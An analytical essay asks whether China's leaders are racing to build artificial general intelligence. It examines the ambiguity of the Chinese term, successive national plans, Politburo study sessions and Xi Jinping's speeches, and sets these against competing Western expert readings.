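# Whether China's leaders see artificial general intelligence as a race to win

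## What it would mean for Beijing to be racing, and how its intentions can be read

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Several American companies are trying to build it, and many American officials and forecasters assume that the Chinese state is trying to build it first. Specialists on China disagree about whether it is. In September 2025, The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* dismissed the race as a "powerful, yet misleading narrative". A month later, Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* argued nearly the opposite, that the Party has fused the pursuit of AGI and the practical use of AI into one state-directed project. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, takes a position between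 the two, arguing that AGI is becoming a higher priority for China's leaders but is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley. For *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), the journalist Thompson interviewed a dozen experts and found that there was less confidence than before that China had little interest in AGI.

The disagreement is partly about words, because AGI has no agreed definition and the choice of definition can decide the answer before anyone considers the evidence. CNAS uses a loose definition, human-level performance on a wide variety of tasks. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology that published a debate between an imaginary believer and an imaginary sceptic in early 2025, defined it as AI that can surpass people in essentially every relevant cognitive domain. Eddie Wu, who runs the Chinese technology company Alibaba, has spoken of AI that can perform more than 80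 per cent of human capabilities, and immediately turned to the size of the market this would create. Superintelligence goes further, meaning AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. The Chinese phrase for AGI can be read as either superintelligence or versatile AI. An analyst who assumes the first meaning will probably find little of it in Chinese plans, while one who assumes the second will find a good deal.

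Racing to AGI is usually contrasted with diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use across firms, public services and households. Diffusion is the purpose of AI Plus, the Chinese government's August 2025 programme for adopting AI across the economy and society. A government can work hard at diffusion without holding any view about AGI.

### Four claims that pass for one

"China is racing to AGI" usually bundles together four claims about the country's leaders:

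1. They want China to lead the world in AI.
2. They want AGI as a goal in its own right, beyond useful AI in general.
3. They believe that whoever gets AGI first gains a decisive and lasting advantage.
4. They commit money, chips and people on the strength of that belief.

Beijing is racing in the strict sense only if its leaders believe AGI would bring a decisive advantage and commit resources because of that belief. One can accept that they want to lead in AI and still deny everything else on the list. An essay in American Affairs calls the wish for leadership "beyond dispute" but argues that Chinese officials measure success differently from Americans. The word "race" obscures that difference because it is used for contests with different goals. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, says Chinese officials are intent on adoption they can monitor and steer, yet still calls the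 contest a war for supremacy. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* applies the word to efficiency, adoption and building AI into physical machines, and describes AGI as a lesser concern for most Chinese developers.

A government can also want AGI without racing for it, just as governments want fusion power and consider it worth funding for decades. The national Five-Year Plan of March 2026 includes an instruction to "explore pathways" toward AGI, and Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, emphasizes the difference between exploring and racing. She calls the leadership "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". ChinaTalk defines being "AGI-pilled" as believing that AGI will probably arrive within years rather than decades, and that this justifies very large investment now.

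The American argument rests mostly on the belief that AGI would give a decisive advantage. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, one of Thompson's interviewees, attributes to the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, the view that a China with superintelligence could demolish American cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the country permanently subservient. Sheehan doubts this and says that nuclear security specialists also find it hard to accept. CNAS argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and might fail. Xi Jinping could hold the belief whether or not it is true. But a leadership that expected AGI to be valuable but not decisive would have much less reason to hurry. It could let others pay for the discoveries and follow closely behind. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, also speaking to Thompson, says Chinese AI companies see themselves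 this way.

Fear of the United States makes Beijing's intentions harder to read. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute thinks that Chinese leaders increasingly suspect the United States of seeking AGI to gain and use a decisive advantage over China. If they thought the American effort might succeed, they could start racing even if they had never wanted such an advantage for themselves. They would also spend heavily on chips if they only wanted to protect themselves against American chip export controls, and that spending would look much the same from outside.

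Whether China's leaders believe they are racing matters because American policy depends on the answer. Thompson often hears the argument that America must slow down before it builds something that escapes human control, but can't unless China does, and China won't. If Chinese leaders don't believe that getting to AGI first would be decisive, the claim that China won't slow down needs another justification. There may be one, since a government that wants AI for economic growth can also refuse a pause. And leaders who were racing might still sign a safety agreement if accidents frightened them enough. So the answer affects what each side could offer the other more than whether a deal is possible. CNAS advises Washington to set up diplomatic channels with China on AI, but also to rehearse when it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI and to prepare to steal the technology if China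 gets it first. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) recounts that in November 2026 President Trump said he and Xi had agreed to work on "joint guardrails".

### Who speaks for the Chinese state

In China the government carries out the Communist Party's decisions. Xi Jinping leads the Party as General Secretary, and is also state president and chair of the commission that commands the armed forces. Below him is the Politburo's seven-member Standing Committee, followed by the full Politburo. The Politburo's real power rests with the Standing Committee, according to Asia Society's *Understanding the Black Box of Chinese Politics*. The State Council, the cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, turns the Party's decisions into government policy. Ministries write the detailed plans, and local governments spend much of the money. Around these bodies are Party newspapers and journals, and scholars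 at state institutions who advise the leadership and sometimes give it lectures.

All of these people publish, and foreign analysts quote them all as "China". The best guide to their relative weight is Wang (2025), *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a study for the research organisation RAND. Wang ranks documents that leaders approve collectively highest because they result from long bargaining. A Party Congress report, for example, takes about a year and draws several thousand proposed revisions. Among newspaper articles, he ranks editorials in the *People's Daily*, the Party's main paper, first, followed by pieces signed "commentator" and then ordinary articles. The table below places speeches and ministry plans according to who issues them.

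| Text | Who stands behind it | What it is good evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Party Congress report, Central Committee decision, Five-Year Plan | The leadership as a body | Settled policy, in very general wording |
| Speech by the General Secretary | Xi Jinping | What Xi wants, sometimes years before the Party agrees |
| State Council or ministry plan | The government bodies that carry out policy | Concrete tasks, and how officials understand the policy |
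| *People's Daily* editorial or commentator article | The Central Committee, which approves the view | How the Party wants its policy understood |
| Signed article by an official or scholar | The author | One influential opinion, perhaps among several |

Xi's own speeches come second, even though officials must check new Party rules against them and a sentence from Xi usually outweighs anything a committee has written. Wang's main case shows that the Party can take years to adopt his position. In 2014 Xi began pressing it to give national security equal weight with economic development, which had been the first priority since 2002. The plenum communiqué of 2015 and the Five-Year Plan that followed kept development first. The collective documents adopted his formula, an "integrated approach to development and security", only in 2020. Its appearances in Chinese newspapers rose from 40 in 2019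 to 655 in 2020 and 1,594 in 2021. Wang admits that nobody could have identified the resistance with confidence in 2014, because the lack of a response became clear only once the response came. The same caution applies to a phrase about AGI that entered a Five-Year Plan in March 2026.

An article's authority depends as much on who signs it as on where it appears. In 2015 the head of the Central Committee's own Party history office published an account of Xi's "Chinese Dream" under his own name in the *Beijing Daily*, and Wang counts it as only semi-authoritative. *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's theoretical journal, prints pieces by its editorial department alongside articles that individual officials sign. By Wang's ordering, the February 2025 *People's Daily* article that ChinaTalk's believer emphasizes is the view of one well-placed scientist. In it, Gao Wen, a laboratory head who once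 briefed Xi on AI, wrote of a transition from weak to strong AI and of great-power competition.

### How a phrase travels, and why officials copy it

Party leaders argue in internal channels that outsiders cannot read. When they agree, or at least want to appear to, they put the result into a set phrase, a *tifa*, and release it through official media. Officials then repeat it word for word, so small changes in wording are meaningful. Even Party members miss some of these changes, which is why Party experts spend the following months publishing explainers, according to the Center for Strategic Translation's *How to Read a Party Congress Report*.

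This repetition is called *biaotai*, or declaring one's position. It shows loyalty, and careers depend on it. Wang quotes a local official who told a researcher that a work report that lists plenty of achievements but doesn't mention the tasks set from above "is not a good report". After the Politburo studied AI in April 2025, officials in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong provinces called special meetings to implement Xi's instructions. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* records that within days, Zhejiang's Party secretary promised a new computing system and faster AI adoption.

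Local governments can spend a lot of money when they copy national priorities. DigiChina's *Forum* on technology in the new Five-Year Plan describes local governments that rushed to build data centres to meet national targets, often with little regard for demand or for what the power grid could supply. This is evidence that officials respond to targets, but poor evidence that anyone in the provincial capital has a view about AGI. A local plan that mentions AGI may therefore contain little AGI research. Projects labelled as AI adoption may also contain more of it than their labels suggest. Qian found that state-backed laboratories presented research aimed at AGI as a contribution to AI Plus because that was the approved heading.

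For the same reason, counting words in a single document is a bad method. Many analysts noticed that "security" appeared 91 times in the 2022 Party Congress report, up from 54 in the previous one, and drew conclusions about priorities. Wang objects that a phrase's importance depends on where it appears in major documents and who takes it up afterwards. In 2012 a Central Party School newspaper gave Chinese readers much the same warning.

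### Inside a Politburo study session

Much of the argument about AGI depends on the Politburo's "collective study sessions". It has held these since 2002, separately from the roughly monthly meetings where it discusses policy proposals and progress. Hart (2021), in *The CCP’s Shifting Priorities*, counted 151 sessions by mid-2021, about eight a year. Typically an expert lectures and offers recommendations, members ask questions, and the General Secretary closes with a speech. Politburo members and Party offices propose the topics, and Xi probably has the final word. The April 2025 session was the second on AI, after one in 2018.

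The lecture is carefully prepared. *The Collective Study Sessions of the Politburo* (Lu, 2007) describes the routine under Xi's predecessor, Hu Jintao. A ministry assembled a research team, which usually had three months to prepare. Two central Party offices vetted the text, and officials attended two or three full rehearsals, where they corrected even the lecturers' volume and pace. The session lasted two hours, with ten minutes for Hu's summing-up. Staff of the Central Committee's General Office told reporters that the sessions did more to get policy carried out than to improve decisions. The sessions' role in getting policy carried out has grown under Xi. Officials have replaced many of the scholars as lecturers, and *The Chinese Communist Party Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2021), a National University of Singapore brief, even uses the phrase "policy signalling or political charade".

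The public learns about the discussion through a report by Xinhua, the state news agency. For the 2025 session, this report is the fullest account available. It is an edited summary because it is meant to tell officials and industry what to do. The Party keeps its disagreements internal and publishes the position it has settled on. If the report doesn't mention AGI, perhaps nobody in the room raised it, or perhaps the editors saw no reason to include it.

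DigiChina's *Forum* on that session shows how widely interpretations can differ. Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, concluded from the report that China's leaders think they can win through adoption and are not chasing AGI. Triolo, reading the same text, wrote "game on for AI supremacy". Helen Toner of Georgetown University saw the choice of lecturer, Zheng Nanning, a specialist in computer vision and pattern recognition, as a sign that the Politburo had no special interest in AGI or large language models. Qian takes Zheng as her most direct example of AGI-minded scientists gaining influence at the top, since he has his own conception of AGI, as machines that perceive and act in the physical world. Toner and Qian both describe Zheng fairly, but neither can know what he told the Politburo, so his selection is weak evidence for either reading.

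### The kinds of evidence

No single text settles whether Beijing is racing, so analysts combine several kinds of evidence that bear on different claims. National plans and leaders' speeches help most with whether AGI is a goal at all. AI Plus and the state's research programmes show where officials are directing effort, while budgets, chips and organisation indicate how much they have committed. Company founders talk about AGI most freely, but analysts need a further argument to show that they speak for the state. Warnings in Party media and proposals to foreign governments give some idea of how the leadership weighs danger against advantage. There is little direct evidence on whether leaders believe AGI would bring a decisive advantage, so analysts mostly infer this from the other evidence. Silence doesn't prove much either, because companies can do the work without using the vocabulary.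 In February 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax said that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code, but Qian notes that it did not mention recursive self-improvement, the American term for AI systems doing the work of building better ones.

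## The Chinese phrase translated as AGI and where national documents use it

The Chinese term for AGI is *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). *Rengong zhineng*, literally "man-made intelligence", is the ordinary term for AI. *Tongyong* means usable for many purposes, and its usual opposite, *zhuanyong*, means made for one. Word for word, the phrase means "general AI". Grammatically, it can refer either to AI whose intelligence is general in the way a person's is or to AI that simply has many uses. A chatbot that translates contracts, writes poems and fixes code fits only the second reading, while a machine that could do most intellectual work would fit both.

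William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang, analysts at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, think foreigners make too much of this. They told Mercy Kuo of The Diplomat that the researcher Pei Wang proposed the Chinese phrase for the concept his colleague Ben Goertzel popularised as "AGI" in the early 2000s. Goertzel preferred Wang's word order but kept "AGI" because he feared that people would misread "GAI". Hannas and Chang say that the thousands of Chinese AI documents their team has studied use the Chinese and English terms interchangeably, often with "AGI" in brackets after the Chinese.

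A CSET translator, however, prefers "general purpose AI", arguing in a note to one of the centre's translations that Chinese writers usually mean a broadly capable AI, not one that resembles human cognition.

Both observations can be true because the English term is also loose. The international standard on AI terminology, reproduced by the French vocabulary service Loterre under *artificial general intelligence*, defines AGI as a system that handles a broad range of tasks satisfactorily. In a note, the standard adds that people often use the term in a stronger sense, for systems that can do every task a human can. So a Chinese author who prints "AGI" in brackets may still mean it in the weaker sense.

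Chinese writing about the industry uses the phrase in both senses. In June 2024 the trade paper China Electronics News (2024) wrote that AI had already entered the stage of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, represented by large models, so in that sense China has had it for some time. CCID (2025), a research institute under the industry ministry, included market figures for large language models in a slide deck about the "general AI industry". The brokerage Zheshang Securities, in *政治局会议有哪些值得关注* (2023), a note on a Politburo meeting, took the phrase to mean machines that think like people and can do many kinds of work as people do. It then argued that such machines are needed because connecting devices and firms along a supply chain takes more than single-purpose AI, but that is a reason to want AI that is general in the weaker sense.

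### The line in the 2017 plan

People who claim that Beijing has wanted AGI for years usually cite the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017), known in English as the New Generation AI Development Plan. The plan called for China to keep pace with the world's most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies and applications by 2025, and be a major world centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. General AI appears in a box of research topics rather than in these goals. The first of the box's eight entries, on the theory of big-data intelligence, ends with "data-driven general AI mathematical models and theory", after language, images, reasoning and decisions under incomplete information. Elsewhere in the plan, *tongyong*, the word translated here as "general", describes chips, software and computing architectures.

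This evidence makes it hard to call AGI a goal of the plan. One article denies outright that building AGI was among the plan's goals. A commenter cited it in reply to *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a 2026 forum post, and summarised it as arguing that the phrase should be translated as "general-purpose artificial intelligence". Heide's *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing* similarly finds that the 2017 plan and later documents rarely mention general systems, and that developing them was not an explicit priority for Chinese policymakers.

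The opposing reading also comes from people who know the Chinese text. In a study of Chinese research papers from 2018 to 2022, CSET said the 2017 plan announced China's intent to create "broadly capable artificial intelligence", also called AGI. Jamestown Foundation goes further and treats the line in the box as part of the plan's definition of new-generation AI. It pairs that line with a passage about AI with "strong generalization capabilities" and concludes that generalisable intelligence was a core research target from the start.

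CSET's version is more defensible because it uses the weak sense of the term, though one research topic among dozens is little evidence of an announced intent. Jamestown's version has more serious problems. The line is one item in a list of research topics and does not define anything. "Generalisation" in machine learning means performing well on data outside the training set, which even a system that only reads X-rays needs to do. Jamestown also writes later in the same article that policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the Chinese phrase, which is hard to reconcile with its quotation from the plan.

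Other parts of the 2017 text are better evidence of ambition. One research task is to build "hybrid" systems whose learning and thinking approach or exceed the level of human intelligence, and another is to achieve perception beyond human ability. The hybrid systems combine people with machines, and the accompanying box describes them as having a human "in the loop". The text therefore does include goals of exceeding human abilities, but not under the phrase translated as AGI.

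### The Politburo's sentence of April 2023

The Politburo used the phrase on 28 April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT. Zheshang Securities quoted the sentence that day as 要重视通用人工智能发展，营造创新生态，重视防范风险, meaning that China should attach importance to developing general AI, create a good environment for innovation, and attach importance to guarding against risks.

Some later accounts wrongly call the occasion a study session, including *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) by Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. South China Morning Post's *China’s leadership wants to embrace AI advances but also control risks* describes it as the Politburo's quarterly meeting on the economy, and ChinaTalk's *Xi Talks AGI + The UK’s S&T Policy Renaissance* gives the official topic as the current economic situation and economic work. The Politburo held no study session on AI between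 2018 and April 2025, according to CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025).

The mistake matters because a study session would have dealt with AI alone, while the April 2023 meeting also discussed weak demand, property and electric vehicles. However, a statement from a regular Politburo meeting has the authority of the whole body, and people acted on this one quickly. Zheshang told its clients within the day that general AI would be an important target of policy support, and named seven industries to watch, from smart cars to smart education.

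ChatGPT was in the news at the time of this meeting, and the simplest explanation is that the leaders meant systems of that kind and wanted China to have good ones. The sentence has no deadline and no reference to a rival, and its drafters used the same verb, "attach importance to", for development and for risk. However, Heide dates a shift in the government's thinking to this meeting, and the South China Morning Post translated the phrase as AGI.

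More than two years later, the main national document on AI apparently did not use the phrase. The opening of the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), which launched AI Plus, gives the programme's purposes and its targets up to 2035 without it. Concordia AI's chronology lists no use of the phrase in a major national document between the 2023 meeting and the 2026 plan. Jamestown argues that the 2025 document turned AGI into a benchmark of national modernisation, but the passages it quotes don't contain the phrase. They are about intelligent agents, large models for science and companies built around AI. These arguably lead towards AGI, or even amount to it, but that is Jamestown's inference. If the 2023 sentence had started a national campaign for AGI, the August 2025 document would have been the obvious place to name it.

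### The clause in the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan

The phrase returned in March 2026 in the Five-Year Plan for 2026 to 2030, the *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要*. The clause is 探索通用人工智能发展路径, "explore development paths for general AI". It closes a sentence about encouraging innovation in four other fields:

- multimodal AI, which handles text, images and sound together;
- agents, which carry out tasks by themselves;
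- embodied intelligence, meaning AI in robots and other machines;
- swarm intelligence, in which many units work together.

The sentence before concerns more efficient ways to train and run models. The one after covers developing general-purpose large models alongside industry-specific ones, and there the plan uses *tongyong* in its everyday sense, as the opposite of *zhuanyong*. The passage is in the second section of chapter 12 of the plan, which has 62 chapters and runs to about 140 pages.

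In the neighbouring sentence, officials use *tongyong* to mean ordinary versatility, which favours the weak reading of the AGI clause. But that sentence also gives a separate instruction for today's general-purpose models. If *tongyong rengong zhineng* meant only those models, the clause about exploring paths would be close to redundant, so the drafters probably had in mind something that does not exist yet, or that nobody yet knows how to build. The text does not specify how close to human ability it would have to come.

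Most specialists read the clause as a cautious first reference to AGI. Kendra Schaefer's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance*, for the research firm Trivium China, calls it the first explicit reference in a major national policy document. Concordia AI counts it as the first since the Politburo's remark of 2023. Neither counts the 2017 plan, which DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) introduced as "seminal". Their claim holds only if the research topic in the 2017 box doesn't count as a reference to AGI. The phrase had already appeared in a plan for one technology, but its appearance in the plan for the whole country is certainly new.

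Schaefer reads "explore" as a hedge. She suggests that Beijing is not convinced that scaling (training ever larger models with ever more computing power) is the only route to more general AI, and that it may not want to base national strategy on a contested concept. Concordia AI finds no near-term timeline and no confidence in any single approach. It adds that the instruction to develop general and specialised models together shows that Beijing is not relying only on scaling.

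Some of this openness comes from the English translation. Chinese nouns do not show number, so the clause could equally mean one path or several. It also has no preposition that matches "for" or the more purposeful "toward" that some translators use. The four fields named just before the clause are better evidence that the drafters had no single route in mind.

In DigiChina's forum on the plan, the writer Johanna Costigan translates the phrase as "general-purpose AI" and takes "general" to describe how people use the tool. She reads "pathways" as a sign of a long-term aim. She notes that the Premier's work report, which sets the government's tasks for 2026 and came out at the same time, does not mention AGI. In her account, Beijing considers AGI worth researchers' time but is not staking the country's future on it. Triolo, in the same forum, puts "explore" in quotation marks but presents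 the clause as part of a sharper, more security-driven technology agenda.

### The case that it declares a national aim

The forum post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* takes the opposite reading in its title. The post nonetheless calls it puzzling that AGI gets less than half a sentence in 140 pages, and speculates that the drafters didn't understand what it meant. The short mention is poor evidence of that, because the plan also does no more than list nuclear fusion among future industries, and nobody concludes that Chinese planners don't understand fusion.

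A better argument, made in the discussion under the post, is that the 2026 clause will draw in state resources as the 2017 line could not. The 2017 document was not a Five-Year Plan, and the priorities in a Five-Year Plan usually feed into the criteria for promoting provincial leaders. Officials do compete to show that they have carried out national instructions, but this works best when there is something to count. The plan sets a growth rate of at least 7 per cent a year for national research spending but attaches no figure or date to the AGI clause. A provincial leader could satisfy the clause by opening an institute or holding a conference.

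The clause makes general AI a legitimate purpose to cite in a grant application or a local plan. That could matter a good deal over five years, whatever the drafters intended.

### What "explore" commits anyone to

Verbs in a Five-Year Plan indicate how firmly the leadership has decided. *Tansuo* (探索), "explore", usually applies to measures that officials may try out before committing to them. The plan uses it for new ways of regulating emerging industries, for computing facilities outside China's borders, and for giving schoolchildren spring and autumn holidays. Its science chapter distinguishes "goal-oriented" basic research from "free exploration". The plan mostly uses stronger verbs for other priorities.

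| Subject | What the plan tells officials to do |
|---|---|
| Chips, machine tools, basic software and other core technologies | Take "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施) to reach "decisive breakthroughs" (决定性突破) |
| AI Plus | Implement it in full (全面实施) |
| Basic theory and core technologies of AI | Speed up breakthroughs (加快突破) |
| Quantum technology, fusion, brain–computer interfaces and other future industries | Turn them into new sources of growth (成为新的经济增长点) |
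| Very large computing clusters for AI | Assess the case for building them (论证建设) |
| General AI | Explore development paths (探索发展路径) |
| Spring and autumn school holidays | Explore introducing them (探索推行) |

The row on computing clusters bears most directly on whether China is in a race. American companies pursuing AGI have spent enormous sums on such clusters, and a government that expected to reach AGI the same way would want them soon. China's planners have asked only for a feasibility assessment. The plan does use competitive language, but about subjects other than AGI. Martin Chorzempa, in the DigiChina forum, points to its military metaphors and a passage about winning the "strategic initiative" in fierce international competition, and finds striking similarities with the American AI Action Plan. But the military language about fortified positions describes the campaign for core technologies,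 and the passage on strategic initiative comes from a general survey of China's situation. The phrase about seizing the "commanding heights" in AI refers to its industrial application.

There are two reasons not to infer too much from the verb "explore." First, a country short of advanced chips might use its strongest language for chips because it wanted AGI and couldn't build it without them. The same section also uses a firm verb for faster breakthroughs in AI theory, which could serve AGI research without being labeled as such. Second, a government can "explore" a technology and still spend real money on it. Jamestown quotes measures from 2023 in which the city of Beijing set out to explore "new paths" to general AI, almost the same wording as the national clause three years later. Those measures also included funding for research on large-model algorithms.

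By including the phrase in a Five-Year Plan, even just as something to explore, China's leaders collectively accepted that work towards some form of general AI belongs in national policy. This is some evidence that they want AGI as a goal beyond useful AI in general, but its strength depends on which sense of the phrase the drafters intended, which is unclear from the text. Nothing in the text suggests that the leaders expect the first country to reach AGI to gain a lasting advantage. The clause would read the same if they privately believed this and preferred not to publish it, or if they had added the clause to satisfy scientists who lobbied for it.

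The Chinese phrase for AGI is distinct from the one for superintelligence, *chaoji zhineng* (超级智能). Company founders also use the English abbreviation ASI, for artificial superintelligence. Alibaba's Eddie Wu, as quoted by the Jamestown Foundation, used both English abbreviations in a Chinese sentence in 2025 when he said that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal lay beyond it. The AI chapters of the 2026 plan and the Politburo's 2023 sentence contain no term for superintelligence. The characters 超级智能 do appear in the 2017 plan, but in a line about supercomputers, which lists a "large-scale super-intelligent computing" environment next to an AI supercomputing centre.

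## What Xi Jinping and Li Qiang tell the Party and government about AI

Many people worked on the Five-Year Plan, so its clause on general AI may reveal little about Xi Jinping's own wishes. His speeches to officials and scientists are better evidence. If Xi wanted China to reach AGI first, he would eventually have to tell the people who would build and fund it, and such instructions usually reach Chinese officials through his published remarks. Premier Li Qiang's statements matter too, because his cabinet has to secure the computing power and electricity.

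In 2014, well before the current boom, Xi told China's science academies that AI was advancing fast and that the country should plan for it promptly, according to a China Central Television article of July 2026.

### The competitive sentence of 2018

The Politburo held its first study session on AI on 31 October 2018, with the computer scientist Gao Wen as lecturer. Xi told the members that developing AI faster was an important way to win the initiative in global technological competition. In the same sentence he called AI a resource for upgrading industry and raising productivity. In 2026, Gao told China Central Television that he remembered Xi comparing AI at the session to a "head goose", the bird at the front of the formation, because progress in AI pulls other fields along.

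Few of Xi's later remarks on AI are as openly competitive as this one, which he made four years before the release of ChatGPT, when only a minority of AI researchers were interested in AGI. He was already describing AI as a contest between countries when he had little reason to think AGI was near, so similar language in 2025 or 2026 isn't enough by itself to show that AGI is now his goal.

In Party usage, "initiative" (*zhudongquan*) means being able to act on one's own terms instead of reacting to others. Xi has since applied the word to the governance of AI and to new industries in general. A country can have the initiative without being first, provided nobody else can cut off its supplies or dictate the rules, and it can lack the initiative despite being first with an invention because it imports the chips. Neither position amounts to the decisive advantage described in the American argument.

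### 2024: urgency about science, and a line on safety

Xi gave his main science speech of 2024 on 24 June, at a conference that brought together the science academies and the national science awards. He spoke about science as a whole, and China Daily's *Xi calls for strong sci-tech nation by 2035* reports that he asked for more urgency in order to "seize the commanding heights in sci-tech competition and future development". He also acknowledged that China was still weak in original innovation and short of talent (Xi 2024, *Speech at the Nationwide S&T Conference, National Science and Technology Awards Conference*).

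The Central Committee met the following month for its Third Plenum, the meeting in each five-year term that usually deals with economic reform. Its decision called for the country to "institute oversight systems to ensure AI safety", in the translation that Concordia AI researchers Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou gave in DigiChina's forum. The instruction is in a passage on public safety, close to food and drug safety and biosecurity. The decision also called for better ways of developing and managing generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. So the Party's most authoritative texts do sometimes name a particular kind of AI, and in 2024 they named a kind that already existed.

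### April 2025 beside 2018

The Politburo held another study session on AI on 25 April 2025. The official topic was strengthening both the development and the supervision of AI. The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University, where he and his adviser set up China's first institute devoted to AI in 1986. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* adds that he started a national competition for self-driving vehicles.

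Xinhua's summaries of the two sessions are similar enough to compare subject by subject. The table uses CSET's translation for 2025.

| Subject | October 2018 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Win the initiative in global technological competition; hold the commanding heights in core technologies | "Win superiority in the field of AI"; hold the initiative in its development and governance |
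| Basic research | Disruptive breakthroughs in theory, methods, tools and systems; scientists should enter "no man's land" | Breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools; AI should change how research is done |
| Self-reliance | Keep core technologies in China's own hands | Master high-end chips and foundational software; build a Chinese-controlled system of both |
| Application | Follow the needs of the economy and society; use China's data and large market | Be "strongly oriented toward applications"; let companies lead |
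| Risk | Assess and prevent potential risks; keep AI safe, reliable and controllable | "Unprecedented risks and challenges"; set up monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
| Law | Study legal and ethical questions and build up a body of law | Speed up the writing of laws, application rules and ethical criteria |

Most of the 2025 text has a counterpart in the 2018 text. Helen Toner, writing for DigiChina, found this continuity most notable, given how much the technology had changed. The largest change is in how Xi treats self-reliance. In 2018 he spoke of core technologies in general, but in 2025 he named chips and basic software and put self-reliance in the opening instruction. American controls on chip exports to China, which began in 2022, are enough to explain this change.

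In 2025, application also moved into the opening instruction, and Xi attached practical measures to it, including tax policy and government purchasing. On research, the 2018 text is, if anything, more adventurous. Xi told scientists to venture into "no man's land" and asked for disruptive breakthroughs, while in 2025 he asked only for breakthroughs. If a call for basic research is a sign of interest in AGI, these texts suggest that the interest was stronger before ChatGPT.

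In the 2025 summary, CSET translates one of Xi's aims as to "win superiority", while Geopolitechs translates it as to "gain an advantage". The Chinese noun, *youshi*, can mean either, and CSET itself translates it as "advantages" a few paragraphs earlier, in a phrase about China's political system. "Superiority" suggests dominance over a rival, which *youshi* can imply but doesn't have to. CSET translates the other half of the phrase as seizing "this critical moment", and the Chinese does have a sense of getting in early. That is probably the best support in the text for the view that Xi thinks timing matters. He went on to say that getting in early would take better theory, chips and software.

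### What the DigiChina contributors disagreed about

The specialists who discussed the session for DigiChina disagreed more about which paragraph of Xi's remarks was central than about what he had said.

Kristy Loke focused on application, which she connected to the "Four Orientations", a 2020 formula in which Xi set out what Chinese science should serve. She read the formula as putting economic value first and inferred that Beijing believes it can win through adoption. She added that after ChatGPT the government had worked on making data and computing power more widely available instead of picking companies to pursue AGI. This second argument is stronger because it concerns what the government did. The formula gives little support to the first, since it lists the world's scientific frontier first, the economy second, national needs third and public health last. It could be used to justify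 funding for AGI research as easily as funding for industry.

Paul Triolo began instead with the sentence on chips and software. He read it as a response to American policy, particularly a planned US rule on AI chip exports that would have given Washington a say over where other countries could build advanced AI. In his view, Chinese leaders probably see falling behind as a threat to their existence. That would make them determined competitors, but their fear is of being excluded, which a government can fear without having any view about AGI.

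Toner pointed out that the summary doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. It also doesn't mention generative AI, large language models, reasoning models or agents. By April 2025 Chinese regulators had been writing rules for generative AI for two years, and the country was celebrating DeepSeek, whose models had impressed the world that winter. The leaders obviously knew about language models, as Toner acknowledged, yet published a text that left them out. The omission of AGI is therefore weak evidence that the leaders lacked interest in it.

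Johanna Costigan gave the reading most open to AGI. She noted that Xi wanted AI to lead a "paradigm shift" in science, a phrase that AI researchers abroad use for jumps in capability. The *People's Daily* had used it a month earlier in several senses, including redefining the limits of human wisdom. Costigan concluded that policymakers would tacitly support whatever ended up being called AGI if it were economically useful and had basic safeguards. Xi's sentence is weak evidence for this because it is about a change in how scientists work. But eleven months later the Five-Year Plan included general AI as something to explore, which roughly matches the tacit support she predicted.

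Analysts agreed more about risk. Wagner and Zhou wrote that the leadership had never before called AI's risks "unprecedented", and that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual in a document at this level. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment considered it Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI's risks. He expected regulation to follow soon, while Wagner and Zhou doubted that the message would speed up agencies that already had detailed work plans. They noted that Xi had not specified which risks he meant. Existing Chinese rules dealt mainly with political content, privacy and bias, but national security experts had begun to write about more extreme dangers, so the Politburo may have discussed those too.

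Kevin Neville, a writer and researcher, objected to treating China as a special case. He argued that governments everywhere were investing in AI under economic and geopolitical pressure, and that much of what Xi said about self-reliance concerned limiting China's exposure to shocks.

### January and February 2026

In January 2026, at his first formal meeting of the year with ministers, Xi called AI an "epoch-making technological transformation". According to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping says 'epoch-making technological transformation' of AI* (2026), he grouped it with quantum computing and biotechnology and compared it to the industrial revolution and the early internet. TechRadar relied on another technology site rather than a Chinese text, so the quoted wording may not be exact.

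Taken at face value, "epoch-making" is about as strong as language on AI gets, but both comparisons are to technologies that changed the world by spreading over decades, with no finishing line. The industrial revolution is also a warning to a Chinese audience, because the Party's account of modern history blames the country's humiliation in the nineteenth century partly on having missed it. That history would explain a good deal of the urgency about AI even if China's leaders weren't thinking about AGI.

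Xi then warned the same officials against reckless spending by the provinces, and wanted them to fit AI into existing industries in ways that suited local conditions. Earlier enthusiasm had left data centres with idle computing power, which the authorities were trying to sell off. A leader who expected the first country to reach AGI to keep its lead for good might tolerate some waste, or he might oppose scattered provincial projects because he wanted to concentrate chips in a few places.

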